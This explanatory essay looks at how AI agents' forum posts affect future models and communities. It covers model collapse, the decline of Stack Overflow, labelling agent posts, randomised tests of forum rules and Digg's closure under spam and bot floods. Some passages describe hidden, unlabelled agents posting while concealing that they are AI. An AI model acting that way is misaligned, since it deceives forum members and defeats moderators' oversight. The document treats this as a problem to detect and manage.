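Agents' posts could harm future models even if nobody plants them for that purpose. One possible harm is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when each model learns from text written by the previous one.

Suppose 100 forum posts explain why boilers keep switching off, and one of them describes a rare faulty valve. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new posts, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new posts mentions the valve is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover it. The valve can also vanish in a later round, and the chance that it has disappeared within ten rounds exceeds 80%. Rare facts disappear in this example by chance alone, because the models make no mistakes. Real models also add errors.

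Now suppose every model learns from the original 100 posts and everything that models have written since. After ten rounds, there is only about a 5% chance that no generated post has mentioned the valve, and the original post is still in the data.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed the first pattern with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

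Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the severe result depends on throwing the original data away. They proved this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the error of the first model, which learns from real data, the error of the *n*th model is

$$nE \ \text{ if new data replaces old}, \qquad E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \ \text{ if it accumulates}$$

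By the tenth model, the error is 10*E* if each new batch of data replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, the error is 1.55*E* and never exceeds about 1.64*E*, however many rounds follow, because the tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data and its noise has much less effect. Experiments with language models trained on short children's stories showed the same contrast.

The web is closer to accumulation, since most old pages stay online when new ones appear. Generated text may still do harm as it accumulates. In the simplified mathematical model in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), even a small fixed share of generated data could eventually stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argues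 that the most alarming predictions assume conditions unlike those in which developers train models.

As of December 2026, no general collapse has happened. Models have kept improving quickly while AI-written text has spread across the web, and developers deliberately train on some model-written text after filtering it. It is less clear whether models are losing rare knowledge, such as the faulty valve, because that loss would barely change their average test scores.

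### When people stop asking

Old forum posts can't cover a fault in a boiler that went on sale last month, so someone has to report it and someone else has to work out the cause. People who no longer visit the forum and have a chatbot or agent read it for them never see the questions they could have answered.

Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, is the most extreme example. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts:

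| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. PPC Land gives different figures for some months, such as 3,314 for December 2025, but they show the same collapse.

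Questions had already fallen by 47% between the peak and ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline. But they fell by an average of about 7% a year over that period, and by about 71% a year since. If they had continued to fall by 7% a year, the site would have had about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with other question-and-answer sites and estimated that its activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used four comparison sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or asked questions that it answered badly. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this comparison attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that affected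 only Stack Overflow.

Their own study compared 26 Reddit advice communities, on subjects such as law, money and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. Over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because trends in different kinds of community were diverging anyway. This is a good reason to doubt small estimates, including a 25% fall measured over six months, but it doesn't explain how a site could lose 99% of its questions in under four years.

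The kinds of questions that disappeared suggest that chatbots contributed to the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. On popular subjects, for which models had plenty of training data, the share of basic questions fell significantly faster after the release, but on rare subjects the change wasn't statistically significant.

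Advanced questions made up a larger share of the total, but their number seems to have fallen. The main sample covered questions about the programming language Python. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones fell 99%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but this estimate suggests people were adding far less of it.

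Experts may also leave a community for other reasons. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examined Stack Overflow's sister site for developers on the Ethereum blockchain. The number of questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83. However, the share of accepted answers written by the site's highest-ranked members had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. Chatbots can't have caused that earlier loss of experts, though they may have caused much of the later drop in questions.

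Newcomers have left Stack Overflow faster than experienced members, according to research described in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). This could matter more than the fall in easy questions, because some of those newcomers would have become the experts who answer hard ones. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community says people have only changed how they get the site's knowledge. The old answers are still there, but 969 new questions a month can't cover much of the software released since.

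### What a forum can do

A forum can't decide what a search engine ranks highly or what a developer trains on. It can make agents' posts easy to identify outside its own pages, where readers may never see the label on an account. The invented forum already stores the author type and operator with every post, and could send a slightly longer record to anyone who collects its data:

| Field | Example | What a search engine or developer can do with it |
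|---|---|---|
| Author type | AI agent | Leave the post out or give it less weight |
| Operator | The registered member's username | Treat posts from the operator's other agents as one source |
| First posted and last edited | Both dates | Tell an old post from new text in an old thread |
| Source | A link, or "none given" | Check the original |
| Later decision | "Removed: hidden agent" | Delete an earlier copy |

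Developers may ignore these fields, so the words "AI agent, run by" should also appear beside the post in the page's basic HTML, the text that a web server sends before any scripts run. DFRLab found that Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved only empty shells of websites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network whose articles loaded through JavaScript. If a forum puts an agent's post in the HTML but adds the label by script, Common Crawl will save the post without the label. Loading agents' posts by script would keep them out of such archives, but crawlers that run scripts would still collect them.

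A forum can put threads that agents start in a separate section and use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to visit it. Crawlers can ignore that file too, and it can't exclude a single comment within a thread. Search engines that obey it would also miss any useful threads in that section. Excluding the agent that answers questions about rubbish collection would matter little, since a chatbot can read the council's website itself.

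A forum that licenses its discussions has more control, because it chooses what to deliver. It can leave out labelled agents' posts and require the buyer to delete any posts that moderators later trace to hidden agents. The deletion requirement is very important because leaving out labelled posts doesn't remove those by hidden agents. In the earlier example with ten unlabelled agents, agents would still have written one-fifth of the data set. Deletion is of little use if the buyer has already trained a model on the posts.

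The claim about traffic needs a different remedy, since the people who repeated it didn't know its source. When a claim starts to matter in an argument, a moderator can search for its first appearance on the forum and link later posts to it. If the first post gives no source, the moderator can attach a note there, where search engines and chatbots will find it alongside the claim. Members who cite a chatbot should link to the page it used. If that page is newer than the forum's first post and gives no other source, it may be a copy and shouldn't count as confirmation. The claim may also have started outside the forum, because the author of the first post may have read it in a newspaper or heard it at a meeting.

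Finally, the forum can save a dated copy of its archive from before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another from just before it admitted its first agent. The copies should include each post's editing history, because otherwise someone could add generated text to a post from 2019 without changing its apparent age. Selecting posts by long-standing members would be a less reliable way to find human writing. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) followed 9,573 people who had answered questions regularly before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that their answers, too, came to contain more of the words language models favour, especially on programming sites. They may have been using AI or may have picked up its vocabulary, and a developer can't easily tell which.

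## Testing the rules and noticing when they fail

The invented forum now has a long list of rules for agents, and any of them could be useless or harmful. One idea was to let agents reply only to posts that nobody has answered for six hours. This might give people time to answer each other, or it might leave newcomers waiting until they give up. If the moderators introduce the rule and watch, they can't distinguish its effect from a forum's usual month-to-month changes. A randomised test avoids this by letting chance decide where the rule applies.

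### Planning a test with the members

Volunteers can run such tests themselves. Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) describes a free program that detects each new post, assigns it at random to a group, applies the change and records what happens. According to CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, communities that use the program plan the experiment with the researchers, can end it at any time and must keep it transparent to members throughout. Nathan Matias, who developed the program, and colleagues tested a reminder of the rules on randomly chosen posts in Reddit's r/science. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that posts with the reminder were 70% more likely to attract comments from new users.

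The invented forum could test its six-hour rule like this:

1. For four weeks beforehand, the moderators record a baseline, which shows how much each measure varies in ordinary weeks.
2. They tell members what will change, when, what they will measure and how to object.
3. They publish the result that would persuade them to keep the rule.
4. For the next four weeks, software applies the rule to half of all new threads, chosen at random.
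5. They publish the results, even if the rule did nothing.

The Zurich researchers thought disclosure would ruin their experiment, but here the agents carry labels, so the moderators have nothing to hide.

Two or three measures are enough to test a rule. If the moderators check 20, on average one will show a statistically significant change by chance at the usual one-in-20 threshold, even if the rule has no effect. The main measure could be the share of people's posts that get a reply from another person within two days. The others could be the share of newcomers who post again within two weeks and the number of reports to moderators per 100 posts. All three should count only what people write, since agents' replies can hide a lack of human ones.

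A test can also miss a rule's effect when the outcome it measures has little room to improve. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) put 520 consenting Americans in six private Reddit communities. Reminders to be civil didn't reduce toxicity, but it already averaged only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

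The baseline can include a survey. Smith, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Governance Bots on Sense of Virtual Community*, developed seven questions from 820 responses on Reddit. Four cover how much a community's bots help, and three cover the problems they cause. The questions are about bots that help run a community, so the forum would have to adapt them for agents that join the conversation.

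### Randomising threads instead of comments

If the software chooses at random which individual comments agents must leave alone for six hours, the test could understate the rule's effect, because people in a thread read each other's comments. For example, if an agent immediately asks Ana a question and Ben answers it, the agent has affected Ben too, even if his own comment was one that agents had to leave alone.

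*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found this kind of influence when software deleted rule-breaking comments. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion slightly reduced later rule-breaking by other users. In longer threads it had no significant effect, perhaps because fewer people would have seen the comment. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) shows that a test can miss effects when it randomises individual users. When whole clusters of connected users got a change to "stories", posts that viewers can reply to, the number of active creators who received feedback fell by 1.2%. When the researchers randomised individual users instead, the effects on creators were smaller and not statistically significant.

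The forum should therefore assign whole threads when they open. To keep the groups similar, the software can apply the rule to two of every four new threads in each section. The results should include every thread, even those nobody answered, because the rule may affect which threads grow.

Some decisions shouldn't be randomized. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied comment removal on r/changemyview. For practical and ethical reasons, the study looked for natural comparisons in existing records instead of deleting comments at random. These comparisons gave weaker evidence about cause than a randomized experiment would have.

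### How many threads a test needs

Suppose 37% of people's posts now get a reply from another person, as in the student threads without agents, and the moderators want to detect a rise to 45%. If every post were independent, they would need about 600 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Comments in one thread aren't independent, since a lively thread tends to get replies for everyone in it. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction. If *m* is the number of independent comments needed, *n* the number of comments per thread and *ρ* the correlation between comments in the same thread, then

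$$\text{comments needed per group} = m\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

This is the formula for the effective number of voices turned around. With 20 comments per thread and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 600 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1,740 comments, or 87 threads. The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation within threads | Comments per group | Threads per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 30 |
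| 0.05 | 1,170 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 1,740 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 2,880 | 144 |

Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, though the range is wide. The moderators can estimate their own from the baseline weeks. Longer threads don't help much. At a correlation of 0.1, a thread of 20 comments gives about as much information as seven independent comments, and a thread of 200 gives less than ten would.

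Real threads also vary in length. Rutterford and colleagues give a version of the correction for this, in which *n̄* is the average length and CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average:

$$1+\left[(\mathrm{CV}^2+1)\,\bar n-1\right]\rho$$

If the standard deviation of thread length is as large as the average, which is plausible on a forum with a few huge threads, each group needs 2,940 comments, or 147 threads.

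People on the invented forum write 2,000 posts a day, enough for about 100 threads of 20 posts. The forum could collect two groups of 87 threads in under two days, but members need longer than that to change their habits, so four weeks is still sensible. A forum with 100 posts a day would need about five weeks to collect the same number of threads.

The same arithmetic shows how little some existing experiments can detect. In the study by Chakraborty and colleagues, the 74 students who talked with generic agents were in only three threads. At a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 22 independent people.

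### How effects leak between threads

Members and agents can still move between threads after the threads are randomised. The 40 agents are allowed to write 200 posts a day, or about two per thread. If they have to wait in half the threads, they may use up their allowance in the other half, where each thread would then get up to four agent posts. The test would then compare threads with unusually few agent posts to threads with unusually many. Dividing each agent's allowance equally between the two kinds of thread would prevent this.

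People also move from threads with the rule to threads without it, which can exaggerate the rule's effect. Suppose each group of threads would have had 1,000 comments a day, but the rule makes threads a little less lively and 50 comments shift to the group without it. The groups now have 950 and 1,050 comments, so the rule appears to reduce discussion by almost 10%. If it applied everywhere, those members would have no livelier threads to move to, and the forum might lose no comments.

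Leaks can also hide an effect. A member who gets used to agents answering instantly may stop looking for questions to answer anywhere on the forum. Both groups of threads would then get worse, with no difference between them. The moderators might notice this by comparing the threads without the rule to the baseline.

Randomising whole sections of a forum reduces these leaks. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) followed 97,616 users in 33 Reddit communities for 63 days and found that 97% of their later posts were in the community where they had joined the experiment. But most forums have few sections. With six sections, there are only 20 ways to choose three for the rule, so even a useless rule has a one-in-20 chance of being assigned to the three that would have done best anyway. Oswald and colleagues had two communities for each treatment and found that communities that looked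 similar at the start could quickly diverge. A forum with six sections can get more data from them by switching the rule on and off every two weeks, as long as the effects of one period don't last into the next.

### An experiment with awards on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether awards from people and bots affect Reddit users differently. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the team selected 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users in 12 communities and assigned each to one of nine groups. In eight groups, the user received a $1 badge from an account that looked like either a person or a bot. A message with the badge praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The ninth group, the control, received nothing.

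None of the awards led recipients to write significantly more over the next 12 hours. Those who won a bot's lottery wrote less than the control group. Recipients sent more private replies to the "human" account than to the bot, so they noticed the difference. An earlier Reddit experiment, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, gave anonymous awards to 905 users' posts and found that recipients then posted more often and at greater length. Oda and colleagues suggest that their different result may come from the messages, the smaller number of people per group or changes to Reddit's award system.

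Activity fell in the control group too, because the team had chosen people in the middle of a burst of posting. Without that group, the team might have concluded that every award discouraged people. A forum that introduces a rule after an unusually bad week could make the opposite mistake and credit the rule with an improvement that would probably have happened anyway.

The finding about the bot's lottery is less certain than it looks. The researchers planned to correct for making many comparisons but reported uncorrected results. Comparing eight awards with the control group on nine outcomes makes 72 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 3.6 significant differences on average. They found four, three of them for the bot's lottery. The strongest has a p-value of 0.009, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 0.9% of the time. That is too high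 to pass a correction for just the eight awards, which requires a p-value of about 0.006 or lower.

The study could randomise individual posts because it mainly followed what happened to each recipient afterwards, and most recipients probably never met. The researchers had ethical approval but didn't ask recipients for consent, and the "human" account used the same automated procedure as the bot. A forum that tests its own rules openly doesn't need such deception.

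### Signs of failure

A rule can pass its test and fail six months later, when operators have learned to get around it. Moderators can keep watching for six signs of failure, none of which proves much by itself.

| Sign | What it suggests | Another explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More posts, but fewer pairs of people in conversation | Agents are replacing people's replies | Many newcomers with a single question | Whether regulars still answer each other |
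| Faster replies at all hours | Unlabelled agents | New members in other time zones | Whether the fastest accounts ever take a break |
| Comments becoming more alike | Agents are copying each other, or members use the same AI tool | One big news story | Threads on other subjects |
| Experienced members leaving | They find fewer people to talk to, or resent the rules | Ordinary turnover | What they say when a moderator asks |
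| More accusations of being a bot | Hidden agents | Members use "bot" as an insult | How many members independently suspect the account |
| A growing moderation queue | The rule needs more judgment than volunteers have time for | A volunteer is on holiday | How many reports arrive and how many they clear |

To track the first sign, the moderators measure conversation between people by counting the pairs who replied to each other each week. Suppose weekly posts rise 14%, from 14,000 to 16,000, while the number of pairs falls 22%, from 900 to 700.

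Accusations are the hardest sign to interpret. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) cites research showing that people on Twitter increasingly called others bots to discredit them in political arguments. It also finds that suspicion is more reliable when many people have checked an account independently than when only one has. Members who join in after reading someone else's accusation don't count as independent checks. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* points out that even unfounded suspicion can reduce trust between members, so a rise in accusations matters whether or not the accused accounts belong to agents.

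A small change can make a queue keep growing. If volunteers clear 100 reports a day and 110 arrive, 300 are waiting after a month, and each new report waits three days.

The baseline shows what counts as unusual. If the moderators set the warning level for each sign at the worst 5% of ordinary weeks, six independent signs will produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of weeks. Waiting until the same sign appears two weeks running lowers the rate to about 1.5%, but they shouldn't wait that long during a flood of spam.

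### The closure of Digg

Digg, a site where people share and vote on links, had such a flood from the start. Kevin Rose, who founded it in 2004, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back and relaunched it after a months-long closed trial, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. It opened to the public on January 14, 2026 (TechSpot, 2026), and closed in mid-March.

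In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers arrived immediately because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. AI agents and other automated accounts followed within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors', but these measures weren't enough, and it could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

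Another reason Mezzell gave was that people didn't want to leave the communities they already had elsewhere. Digg said on X, in a post quoted by Daily Dot, that it hadn't found "the right product-market fit yet", meaning a product that enough people wanted. The two problems probably made each other worse. If bots write 1,000 posts a day, they produce 10% of the posts on a site where people write 9,000, but two thirds on one where people write 500.

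The statement doesn't give the number of real members, the share of votes cast by bots or the number of people banned by mistake, so outsiders can't tell which problem mattered more. Bots are also a less embarrassing explanation than a lack of interest, though Mezzell admitted both. Digg later returned as a site that collects AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

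A new forum can reduce the same risk by opening gradually. Its closed trial provides a baseline of mostly human activity. It can then admit a limited number of accounts each week and pause if the signs worsen. It can also mark links from new accounts so that search engines give them little or no weight, which removes one reason for spammers to join.

### When to tighten, loosen or drop a rule

The moderators of the invented forum said in advance that they hoped the share of people's posts that get a reply from another person would rise by eight percentage points. With 87 threads per group, the 95% range extends about 5.5 points on either side of the result.

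| Measured change | 95% range | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Up 8 points | Up 2.5 to 13.5 | Keep the rule |
| Up 3 points | Down 2.5 to up 8.5 | Extend the test |
| No change | Down 5.5 to up 5.5 | Drop it, or loosen it if it serves another purpose |
| Down 8 points | Down 13.5 to 2.5 | Drop it |

Before dropping a rule, a forum should check whether agents obeyed it. If agents ignore the rule in half the threads, one that would have produced an eight-point gain may appear to produce only a four-point gain. In that case, the forum should first tighten enforcement, for example by having the software refuse early replies, and then test the rule again.

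Loosening a rule makes sense when it works but mostly catches the wrong people, or takes volunteers more time than it saves. The moderators can shorten the wait from six hours to two in half the threads and see whether the benefit remains. In an emergency they may have to tighten a rule without a test, but they can set the change to end on a certain date unless they renew it.

### Handling appeals

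The forum should tell anyone it restricts which rule they allegedly broke, what the evidence was and how to appeal. A person should answer appeals. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested chatbots that talked to people who had posted toxic comments, and several users resented a bot telling them what to do. One participant thought AI was the only effective way to moderate, but still wanted "a human look at appeals".

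Several reviewers are better than one if they decide separately. If three reviewers each wrongly judge 20% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 10% of cases. If they read each other's verdicts first, most of that advantage may disappear. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit community that tries to identify AI-generated media together, and warns that crowds can also fail systematically. Reviewers therefore need evidence from the account's history as well as their impression of its writing. While they decide, the account can keep posting once a day, which limits the harm if it belongs to an agent and lets a person stay in the conversation.

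The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes moderators make, because many people leave without appealing. Suppose the forum removes 100 accounts, 20 of them appeal and 12 win. The moderators then review a random 40 of the 80 that didn't appeal and find eight more mistakes, which suggests 16 among all 80. The forum has probably removed about 28 people wrongly, more than twice the number who won appeals. It should restore the accounts it knows it removed wrongly and review the 40 it hasn't checked.
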